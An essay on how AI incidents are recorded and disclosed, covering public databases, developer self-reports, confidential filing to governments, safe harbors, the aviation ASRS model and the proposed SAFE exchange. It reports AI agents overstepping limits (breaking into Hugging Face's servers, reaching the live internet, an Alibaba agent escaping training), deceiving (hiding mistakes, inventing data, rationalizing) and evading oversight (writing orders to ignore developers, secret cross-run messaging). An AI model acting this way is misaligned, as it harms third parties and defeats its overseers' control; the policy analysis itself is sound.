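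The editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, then fills in who developed the system, who deployed it, whom it harmed and which products were involved. In practice, naming a company means giving it its own page that lists the incidents in which it appears. Other contributors, including CSET, have added schemes that classify incidents by type of harm or technical cause.

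Editors can later revise an entry, merge duplicates or attach the company's response, but they do not investigate. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor describe the entries as publicly documented allegations, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". They also warn editors that an "implicated" system need not be solely responsible, and that its developer need not have broken any law.

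In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page was Incident 1828, though the database probably holds slightly fewer incidents than that because merged duplicates leave gaps in the numbering. McGregor counted 6,173 source reports in May. The newest entry shows how much the database depends on its sources for names. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that agents run by a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, had tried to exploit Epoch's website during a test. Trajectory told Epoch that the agents were publicly available frontier models, but Epoch had not verified which ones, so it named neither the models nor their developers.

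AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in a similar way but accepts controversies as well as harmful events. It includes an entry on ChatGPT producing gibberish in 2024, which the AI Incident Database would probably treat as an ordinary product error. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the two databases in May 2024, when AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657. They had only six data fields in common. AIAAIC recorded countries and sectors, which the AI Incident Database did not, but it lacked that database's field for the people harmed and showed its harm data only to premium members.

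Counts of AI incidents evidently depend a good deal on who compiles them. The OECD monitor, which processes a feed of news articles, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026.

### A pattern in 296 deepfake incidents

Abraham and colleagues, including McGregor, studied how the deepfake problem had developed, using 296 deepfake incidents, with 1,114 reports, recorded in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. Raw monthly counts would be misleading because they rise whenever deepfake tools become more common or the press becomes more interested. So the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each month's count from how often people searched Google for "deepfake" and from the availability of deepfake tools, which they estimated from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They then ran an algorithm on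 the variation the model left unexplained to find dates when its level shifted.

The algorithm found a rise starting in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and the level stayed high for 43 months. The result held when the researchers varied the model's main settings. The unexplained excess fell sharply after TikTok adopted a policy on such videos in August 2020, but did not fall after broad measures such as the EU AI Act.

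No single victim could have seen this. But popularity among programmers only roughly indicates how many people make deepfakes, and the researchers caution that their results describe reporting, not the true rate of harm. They also didn't need companies' names, since the people who make deepfakes are often anonymous. The study is better evidence for publishing individual cases than for naming anyone in them.

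### What developers publish on their own

Some frontier developers now publish incidents themselves. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
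- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
- Models uploaded task data to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, once in October and once in January.
- Models exchanged requests and answers across training runs through an internal software server. This appears to be the message board that OpenAI had already described in August.
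- Cooperating agents uploaded a workbook to public sites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Few if any of the six cases above would meet California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI is publishing more than the state would receive in confidence.

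OpenAI also chooses what to publish. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to disclose the simpler ones within 6 or 12 business days, but staff who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal only to senior leadership. The October file upload became public about eleven months later, though OpenAI may not have noticed the upload when it happened. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

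Anthropic has published its own accounts of incidents, including the visa applications and the false police tip. In July and August it also described tests in which its Claude models reached the live internet. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), Anthropic blamed a test in which Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, and in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website. On the day the July account appeared, Tim Hua argued on the forum LessWrong that all three models had rationalized what they did, and urged Anthropic to examine their internal states before deciding what they had believed. Anthropic's August account listed a related question as unanswered. Outsiders can challenge a company's explanation of an incident only if they know the incident happened.

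J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab think this is too little to rely on. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), they note that after the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. A developer may also be unable to see an incident at all, because once it releases a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machine. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy AI systems.

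### What registers built from news get wrong

The obvious objection to today's public registers is that they record what journalists noticed. Abraham and colleagues also provide the best test of this. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, and none in more than half the months, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers also used each series separately to judge how serious the problem was in a given month, and the two judgments agreed barely more often than by chance.

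The comparison is a little unfair, because the database includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas with a human supervising. But anyone using it to judge whether self-driving cars were getting more dangerous would largely be guessing. Even a complete count of crashes would not answer that question without the mileage. Gailmard and colleagues raise the same problem for AI in general, since few outsiders know how often people use a given model.

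Famous companies and English-language newspapers also feature heavily. In the 2024 data that Agarwal and Nene examined, Tesla, Facebook and Google were the most frequently named deployers, The Guardian was the largest source, and four named people had submitted about half of all incidents. The pool of submitters has not obviously widened since. The AI Incident Database's contributor list credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, nearly ten times as many as the next named person.

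One editor's curiosity can therefore affect which incidents the collection contains. Of the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026, at least 15 came from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated election videos there had prompted a deliberate search through older local news, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Such searches distort the totals but also enrich the collection, and this one preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored.

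Errors are harder to assess, since nobody seems to have checked a large sample of entries against the facts. If a newspaper blames the wrong company, the register will probably repeat the claim and add "allegedly". Claims can also gain authority when they are repeated. In early 2026 Atherton wrote on the database's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later The Guardian reported that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and attributed this to a "study". Abraham and colleagues use the episode to warn that such statements need care. McGregor has listed the Guardian article among the database's achievements.

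### Making companies file

Advocates reply that most of these faults come from relying on volunteers and journalists, and that a legal duty to report would fix them. Agarwal and Nene recommend sector-specific laws that require or encourage reporting. Gailmard and colleagues would require the main AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events, and let users and other companies report the rest voluntarily. California's rules for self-driving cars show that the idea can work. The state names the company in each collision report it publishes, little-known companies must file too, and anyone can use the mileage reports to calculate a collision rate.

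Such a register would be harder to run for AI in general, because companies still disagree about what counts as an AI incident, whereas a collision is easy to recognise. Matias and Zhang expect transparency to be unreliable until common standards exist. They also think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose making reports cheaper to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. A duty to report can't be enforced against someone who makes a deepfake anonymously. A company that reports on itself may also get the cause wrong or describe it too favourably.

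The bigger gap in the reply is that developers can be required to file reports without the reports being made public. If every developer had to report to a government office in confidence, officials would have the complete record that news-based registers lack. The case for a public register therefore also depends on advocates' other claims, that outsiders will find what officials miss and that officials will do more when people are watching. The drug-safety work supports the first claim fairly well. The second is plausible, but the AI registers have produced little direct evidence for it so far.

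McGregor has doubts about how much companies will share. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) attributes their silence mainly to liability, because a plaintiff's lawyer would ask a court to order the release of any candid record of harm. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability, and advises governments to begin with security incidents, where sharing is already normal. For the longer term, McGregor wants "blameless" reporting on the model of aviation, which treats a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. Blameless reporting can still name companies, since American air-accident investigators publish detailed reports that identify the airline. But an AI company deciding whether to file a report will also consider who might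 sue, and whether publicity would make it report less is a separate and disputed question.

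## The case for confidential reports to government

Few people dispute that officials should know at least something about serious AI incidents, but people disagree about whether anyone else should. Those who say "no" or "not yet" have different reasons. Some of these reasons would justify keeping a whole report confidential permanently, and others withholding a few paragraphs for a month.

### Weaknesses that are still open

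An incident report may explain how to repeat the incident. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's server software. If a public register had described the flaw that day, other JFrog customers would have been exposed until they could install a fix. In an early collection of ideas on AI incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues warn that it is dangerous to share details of active threats before anyone has fixed them, and suggest that a regulator could keep many reports confidential.

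Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell whoever can fix it, wait, and then publish. The experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier AI bill recommended much the same. They thought companies could safely publish general details of a model's risks but should notify suppliers before disclosing specific vulnerabilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, reprints a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this advice against the bill. The advice supports delaying the disclosure of specific vulnerabilities, but the groups presented it as a warning about how much SB 53 made companies disclose.

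AI complicates the usual practice. A trick that gets around one model's safeguards may work on others, and nobody can recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Stein-Perlman and colleagues also worry that some reports could advance dangerous lines of research, and no repair would prevent that. A few technical passages might therefore have to stay confidential indefinitely. But attackers rarely gain anything from the date, the harm or the company's name, so this argument supports withholding only the method and the failed safeguard, and usually only until the repair. How much attackers use published details is disputed.

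Keeping a report from the public doesn't make it secure. The trade groups warned that California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) would have to protect companies' risk summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. In Bloomberg Government, Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, points out that when a company hides a breach, the attackers are the only outsiders who know.

### Candid records and lawsuits

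Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to hide parts of a report, mainly what engineers knew and when. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A company's own statement that staff saw an alert and let a test continue would be strong evidence of that failure.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that reporting to a national database could lead to litigation, and that such a policy would then be unlikely to succeed. Supporters of reporting also worry about litigation. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a voluntary system at NIST with confidentiality guaranteed by law. Its forms would accept as much information as possible but require very little, and people could choose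 to reveal their identity only to the system's staff.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or helping their competitors. This argument concerns voluntary exchanges, which a worried company can leave. A company with a legal duty to report doesn't have that option, but it can respond to the same fears by filing a short, carefully worded report that reveals little.

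An exemption from public-records law doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit, so it helps a company mostly by keeping potential plaintiffs from learning that they have something to sue over. That is hard to defend, because those plaintiffs may include people the incident harmed.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, thinks good reporting reduces a company's legal risk. In court, a company has to show it acted reasonably, and a record of reporting and fixing problems is evidence that it did. This seems right for a company that fixed the problem, but the argument won't reassure a company that ignored it.

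Unlike the security argument, the legal argument for confidentiality doesn't weaken after the company fixes the problem. It supports withholding the cause and the internal timeline for as long as someone can still sue, and it might also justify withholding the company's name. But lawmakers could instead publish reports and bar their use as evidence. The evidence on whether companies write less when they expect publication is contested.

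### First reports get things wrong

A company that has to report within 72 hours will often not yet know what happened. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause will give officials "premature and unreliable reports". The trade groups thought even California's 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

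Publishing an early guess about the cause of an incident could unfairly damage the company involved, or a supplier it wrongly blamed. OpenAI, for example, called its first findings on the Hugging Face breach preliminary, and the public account of when its staff first noticed something wrong changed as late as 26 August.

However, this only justifies a delay. An office could immediately publish that an incident happened and withhold the cause until the company has finished investigating. Permanent secrecy may even leave mistakes uncorrected, since California allows but doesn't require companies to amend their reports, and outsiders can't correct a report they haven't seen. Outsiders may know a good deal about an incident. For example, Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

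Thierer has a different complaint about quality. He argues that sweeping mandates burden companies and can produce useless information, and he would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The Forum similarly fears that broad definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones. Both are arguments for requiring fewer reports. California, New York and Illinois combined a narrow definition with secrecy, but a state could adopt a narrow definition and still publish every report.

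### Trade secrets and national security

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A description of how a company trains its models or monitors its agents might well qualify, but the fact that its agents broke into another company on 11 July would not. The trade-secret argument therefore justifies withholding particular technical passages, possibly for years.

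Competitors already share some of this material. Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have had an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security purposes. Such limits work in a small group of companies that have signed a contract, but they can't bind everyone who reads a public register.

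National security is the best argument for keeping an entire report confidential, because sometimes it is dangerous to reveal that an incident happened at all. If an agent broke into a military network, even a one-line public entry naming the network would reveal to an adversary that it was vulnerable. If a model gave someone real help with a biological weapon, naming the model would show others which one to steal.

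Most cases won't be like that. In October Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications, and the next day it published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not name the systems affected (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A department official then supplied the details, including that no agency systems had been compromised. Publishing the incidents and withholding only the names of the systems seems a reasonable approach when government systems are involved.

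### Acting without publicity

An official who can order a company to stop a dangerous test can do so without press coverage. The Assembly committee hoped that California's reporting system would catch potential harms before they became catastrophes and encourage companies and government to cooperate. A bill introduced in Congress in July, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Congress would therefore learn of these threats even if the public did not.

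The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, considers today's databases, which are based on news reports, more useful for holding developers to account than for giving government the comprehensive record it needs.

But even if officials can manage without publicity, it doesn't follow that publicity does harm, so this argument can't justify secrecy on its own. It also depends on which office receives the reports. The Frontier Model Forum itself cautions that an office able to receive reports may not be able to act on them. SB 53 requires OES to review incident reports but gives it no power to order repairs. Robusto favours NIST partly because it is not a regulator, which should reassure companies, but for the same reason NIST can't force them to fix anything. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory reports together with a power to investigate.

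The office also needs some independence. Staff at the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced models were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. If officials can't check a confidential report and nobody else may read it, the system relies entirely on trusting the company.

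### Safe harbors

People who want confidential reports often also propose a safe harbor for honest, timely reporting. Some versions only stop officials from using the report as evidence, so officials can still punish the conduct if they prove it another way. Others reduce the penalty for the conduct itself.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith, so a company that joined but didn't report would lose money.

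Another proposal, which Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote at length from Shrishak, covers only near misses. A company that reported one would get limited immunity from fines and a proof of submission, which it could show regulators if a serious incident happened later. A trusted third party would run the database, so companies would not report directly to the body that could fine them.

In September 2026 GovAI recommended piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. Its other recommendations indicate what a company would have to accept in the same system:

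- reporting near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use
- preserving specified data
- independent investigation of sufficiently serious events
- a plan to fix failures, with checks that the company carries it out
- sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry

Under these terms, the company trades much of its control over the investigation for more lenient treatment. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much leniency it takes to make AI companies candid, and because officials would find it hard to withdraw a permanent promise of leniency from companies that had already confessed.

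The federal government has started moving the same way. At a closed meeting on 12 November, officials from the White House's AI task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report citing an unnamed official. They argued that the standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. A month earlier, the task force had threatened unspecified consequences for developers that failed to report. The advice concerns regulators, so it wouldn't by itself stop an injured customer from suing.

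If protection is temporary, a company must consider what will happen to its reports once the protection ends. In September 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that federal liability protections for voluntary sharing of software vulnerabilities would expire on 30 September unless Congress acted.

Critics think liability makes companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold AI creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also favours liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor". The objection is strongest for the critical safety incidents that state laws cover, because people may have died, and much weaker for near misses, where no victim would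 lose the chance of compensation.

Leniency may not be the only way to get more reports. Herbosch notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but not about a May incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Herbosch suspects this was partly because it was unclear what the law covers, and recommends interpreting the reporting duty more broadly as well as strengthening incentives.

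A safe harbor also weakens the case for secrecy. If nobody can use a report against the company in court, the company no longer needs to keep it secret to avoid lawsuits, though it may still want to protect its reputation.

### Blanket and case-by-case exemptions

Advocates of accountability can accept most of the arguments above and still object to the state laws. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from disclosure as a class, so an embarrassing report gets the same protection as one that would be dangerous to release. The Assembly committee's analysis cites tobacco companies' concealment of their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. If a company filed an equally damning report about an AI model, the public would have no right to see it, even if the report contained nothing that would help an attacker.

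SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, took another approach and would have made the records generated under it available to the public in redacted form. SB 53 lets companies redact their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Companies must keep the unredacted version for five years.

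A case-by-case exemption would apply similar grounds to incident reports. An official would presume that the report is public, check each passage against those grounds, remove what qualifies and release the rest with reasons for the removals. The official would also set a date to review anything withheld only because a weakness had not yet been fixed.

Suppose California had required a report on the Hugging Face breach. A case-by-case rule might have worked like this:

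| Detail | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the breach | Release | Release |
| Servers reached and repositories copied | Release the totals | Release the totals |
| Flaw in JFrog's software | Withhold | Release once customers have had time to update |
| How OpenAI monitors its agents | Withhold | Withhold whatever is still in use and sensitive |
| Staff's decision to let the test continue | Release | Release |

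OpenAI would probably have liked the last row least. SB 53 doesn't let companies redact information because it is embarrassing or could lead to a lawsuit, so legislators who wanted to protect companies from lawsuits would have to add that ground openly and defend it.

Defenders of the blanket rule can reply that it is predictable. A company writing its report in the first few days can't know how an official will judge each passage a year later, so its lawyers will write as if everything might be published. A small office could also release a dangerous detail by mistake and be unable to take it back.

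These are serious objections to judging every sentence separately, but a legislature could get much of the same predictability by setting disclosure rules for each field in advance. It could require OES to publish the date, the company and the type of harm after a fixed period, with a narrow exception for national security, and forbid OES to publish the method before a repair. Companies would then know, before they wrote anything, what the public would see.

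## The case for confidential reports with published lessons

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

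The TWA crew needed to know that pilots were misreading the instruction, but not the other crew's names or airline. For the same reason, supporters of a mixed system for AI would keep each incident report confidential but require someone to publish what others can learn from it. Redaction would instead release the original document with passages missing. The published lessons would go further than the yearly summaries promised in California, New York and Illinois, since a developer couldn't work out from a total what to change.

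### How a pilot reports to NASA

The crash led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots and airlines, to ask NASA to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). ASRS began operating in April 1976 and is the usual model for confidential AI reporting.

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes using a confidential reporting system in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Accascina once clipped the corner of controlled airspace near an airport after another radio call drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nothing bad happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone on a busier day.

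Filing a report like Accascina's is voluntary and open to anyone. Most reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. They go to NASA because the FAA recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community" from trusting the system, according to a statement quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA pays for ASRS, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots.

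A NASA safety analyst reads each report and may call the filer with questions. The analyst then removes anything that could identify the filer, keeping the details of what happened. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that has the filer's name and sends it back, so the filer has proof of filing and NASA no longer has the name.

Two FAA rules protect the filer. The first, a regulation known as 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report to NASA in an enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The second, Advisory Circular 00-46F, spares a pilot who broke a flying rule from a fine or a suspended licence. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule and put that on record. A pilot loses the second protection if any of the following is true:

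- the violation was deliberate
- it involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was not competent or qualified to fly
- the FAA has found the pilot in violation of its rules at any time in the previous five years
- the pilot filed more than 10 days after the violation, or after the date when the pilot knew or should have known of it

ASRS doesn't protect reports of accidents, so a pilot can't avoid the public investigation of a serious crash by writing to NASA. American aviation keeps reports of smaller mistakes confidential and investigates disasters in public. The state AI laws come close to reversing this, because they give the most secrecy to critical safety incidents, which generally involve death, injury or catastrophe. ASRS is a good precedent for protecting reports of near misses, but that makes it a poor precedent for withholding reports of fatal incidents from the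 public.

### What NASA publishes

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and, according to NASA, now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed just over half of those, and controllers filed 266.

When a report suggests a hazard that somebody should fix, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to act. Very few reports lead to an alert. NASA issued 36 in February, roughly one for every 250 reports it received, and has issued over 8,150 since the system began.

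The public can search a selection of the reports in NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, which contains the filers' own accounts, without identifying details, and categories that analysts added to make searching easier. NASA does not verify the accounts, and because filing is voluntary, a hundred reports about one runway may mean that it is dangerous or that its users are diligent about reporting. The entries usually leave out the airline but keep the type of aircraft, so a researcher can still look for faults in a particular design. An AI database couldn't easily do the same, because a model's name identifies its developer.

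NASA also publishes research studies and a monthly bulletin, CALLBACK, which reprints excerpts from reports and receives about 1.5 million reads a year. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from nonessential activities during critical parts of a flight. This is NASA's own account, and NASA admits that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented. Still, pilots can read about a stranger's mistake in the bulletin and avoid repeating it, a chance the TWA crew did not have.

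### A version for AI agents

On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Its announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), cites ASRS as an example of how an industry can learn from failures. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft as members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had launched a week earlier. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers within the preceding weeks.

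Nobody runs SAFE yet. Its drafters want it governed independently, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Membership would be open to AI developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

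Members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system does any of three things:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that this is unauthorized

Members would also report certain near misses. A company couldn't avoid reporting by saying that its agent meant no harm. Axios quotes a clause under which a member could explain that it had thought its agent was in a simulation, but would still have to report what happened. These rules would cover the tests in which Anthropic's models reached the live internet. They would also clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, which fell below California's threshold.

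The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication that reported the 72-hour rule and the limits on the public report.

| Deadline | What the member does | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Gives notice of the incident | Affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Gives notice of a "credible" exposure of data | Customers |
| Four business days | Files an initial confidential report | SAFE |
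| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | The public |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs | Not specified in either account |

Suppose OpenAI had been a member in July, and the deadlines had started on 20 July, when it and Hugging Face compared what they knew. OpenAI would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 24 July and publish a preliminary one by 19 August. It actually published preliminary findings on 21 July, so the public would have gained little from the deadlines. SAFE might have made more difference in May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. If that had counted as a reportable near miss, SAFE's analysts could have heard about it more than a month before the attack.

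Members would also have to preserve evidence. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists possible examples, including prompts, records of each action an agent took, software configurations, credentials, human approvals and a complete timeline. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software controlling an agent is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does, and that security experts could use those recordings to choose better safeguards. He also described SAFE as modelled on ASRS, but NASA's ASRS analysts work mainly from what people write, while accident investigators recover and study flight recordings. SAFE would combine the two jobs, so its analysts might understand an incident much better than NASA can from a pilot's recollection.

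The published lessons would be practical. For cases where an agent reaches a real system by mistake, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing network connections by default, listing the targets an agent may touch, having someone independent check that the test environment is sealed, and automatically stopping the agent when it is unclear what it may do. SAFE could also publish tests and detection rules for other companies to run on their own systems. Developers could use these lessons without knowing whose agent had escaped, but a customer choosing between two developers could not use them to tell which had the better record.

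The alliance does not appear to have adopted the plan. Its home page, Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September, when the Linux Foundation took over governance of the whole alliance. More than 120 organisations had joined by the day the draft appeared, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not. Unless they join, SAFE would miss most of the incidents that prompted it, except those a member reported as a victim.

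### Who decides what the lesson is

Under SAFE, the company that had the incident would write the 30-day public report itself, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". The company's lawyers could almost always find a legal reason to limit what it says about its own mistakes. SAFE is also expected to publish some of its findings and recommendations, where this is safe.

Accascina asks whether publication has to be safe for the company whose system failed, the users still exposed, or the researchers trying to understand the weakness, as their interests differ. Accascina accepts that some reasons to withhold information are legitimate, but doesn't want embarrassment or commercial inconvenience to gradually become one.

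Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with exceptions that are "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". A company that wanted to withhold a lesson would have to name a specific danger and put the reason in writing. Somebody else could reject that reason, and any exception would end on a set date. The company could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it should not be "the sole judge of whether publication is safe".

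This seems right, and it fixes a weakness in the draft. A company that has just had an incident knows the dangers of publishing better than anyone, but it also has the most to gain from exaggerating them. The rule is still incomplete because Accascina doesn't specify who would review an exception or how long one could last. A reviewer chosen by SAFE's members might be reluctant to overrule one of them.

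Accascina also objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, the public body that runs ASRS and has nothing to sell. SAFE's draft gives no role to any international public institution. Accascina contributed to a 1998 US government paper that led to the creation of ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, and argues that ICANN took about twenty years to gain the legitimacy it should have had from the start. Bodies such as the OECD could help decide how SAFE classifies incidents and distribute its lessons, including to people outside the alliance, without having a veto or access to the confidential reports. Any pilot can read CALLBACK, and developers who download a model and run it themselves may need an equivalent as much as SAFE's members do.

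### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Pilots file reports with NASA partly to protect their licences. SAFE's members would be organisations, and AI companies have no comparable licence for it to protect. They are most likely to worry about lawsuits, fines, investigations and bad publicity, and SAFE offers no legal protection against any of these. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept giving AI companies the immunity that pilots get, especially after a summer in which AI agents had escaped.

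The evidence that SAFE members preserve could even hurt them. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a short unsigned commentary, quotes a clause saying that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". It points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the records a company had kept for SAFE. This worry is reasonable but easy to overstate, because American companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence anyway once they expect a lawsuit. SAFE would add most to the risk when nobody was yet threatening to sue, because it would require a complete and well-organised file that might otherwise never have existed.

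Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams have long exchanged information about attackers, but usually when their own company was the victim. A SAFE report could be an admission that the company's own agent was the attacker.

Flores also raised a problem that legal protection wouldn't solve. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace knows that controllers or military radar operators have probably noticed, so it makes sense to file a report quickly and claim the immunity. If an agent misbehaves inside a training run, the developer may be the only one who could find out, and sometimes it doesn't recognise what it has found. Flores gave the example of ROME, an agent that escaped during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall flagged the activity, and the team assumed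 it was an ordinary security incident until they matched the firewall's timestamps to their training records. The team mentioned the episode in a much longer paper, and the press didn't cover it for months.

Outsiders can learn of some incidents without the developer's cooperation. A company attacked by an agent may notice, as Hugging Face did. GovAI found that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. But the sources that don't depend on the developer mostly reveal incidents that have already spread outside it, and a near-miss system is supposed to catch problems before that happens. Accascina called Flores's objection a "very good point" and replied only that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record where none exists.

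A closer copy of ASRS would take reports from individual employees. In May, one team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't know about it. An engineer on that team could have described it to an outside body without waiting for the company to decide that it mattered. SB 53 already protects certain employees who take serious concerns about their employer to officials, but the engineer would also need protection for admitting their own mistakes and assurance that a confidentiality agreement didn't forbid the report.

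### Mandatory reports that protect people

If companies have too little reason to report voluntarily, a law can require them to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats how reporting is enforced and whether reporters are anonymous as separate design choices. Lawmakers can therefore make reporting compulsory and still protect reporters' anonymity.

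CSET, the Georgetown research centre, proposed a hybrid of this kind before any of the three state laws existed. It would combine three channels:

- mandatory reports of certain incidents by the organisations involved
- voluntary reports of incidents that the mandate doesn't cover
- citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs

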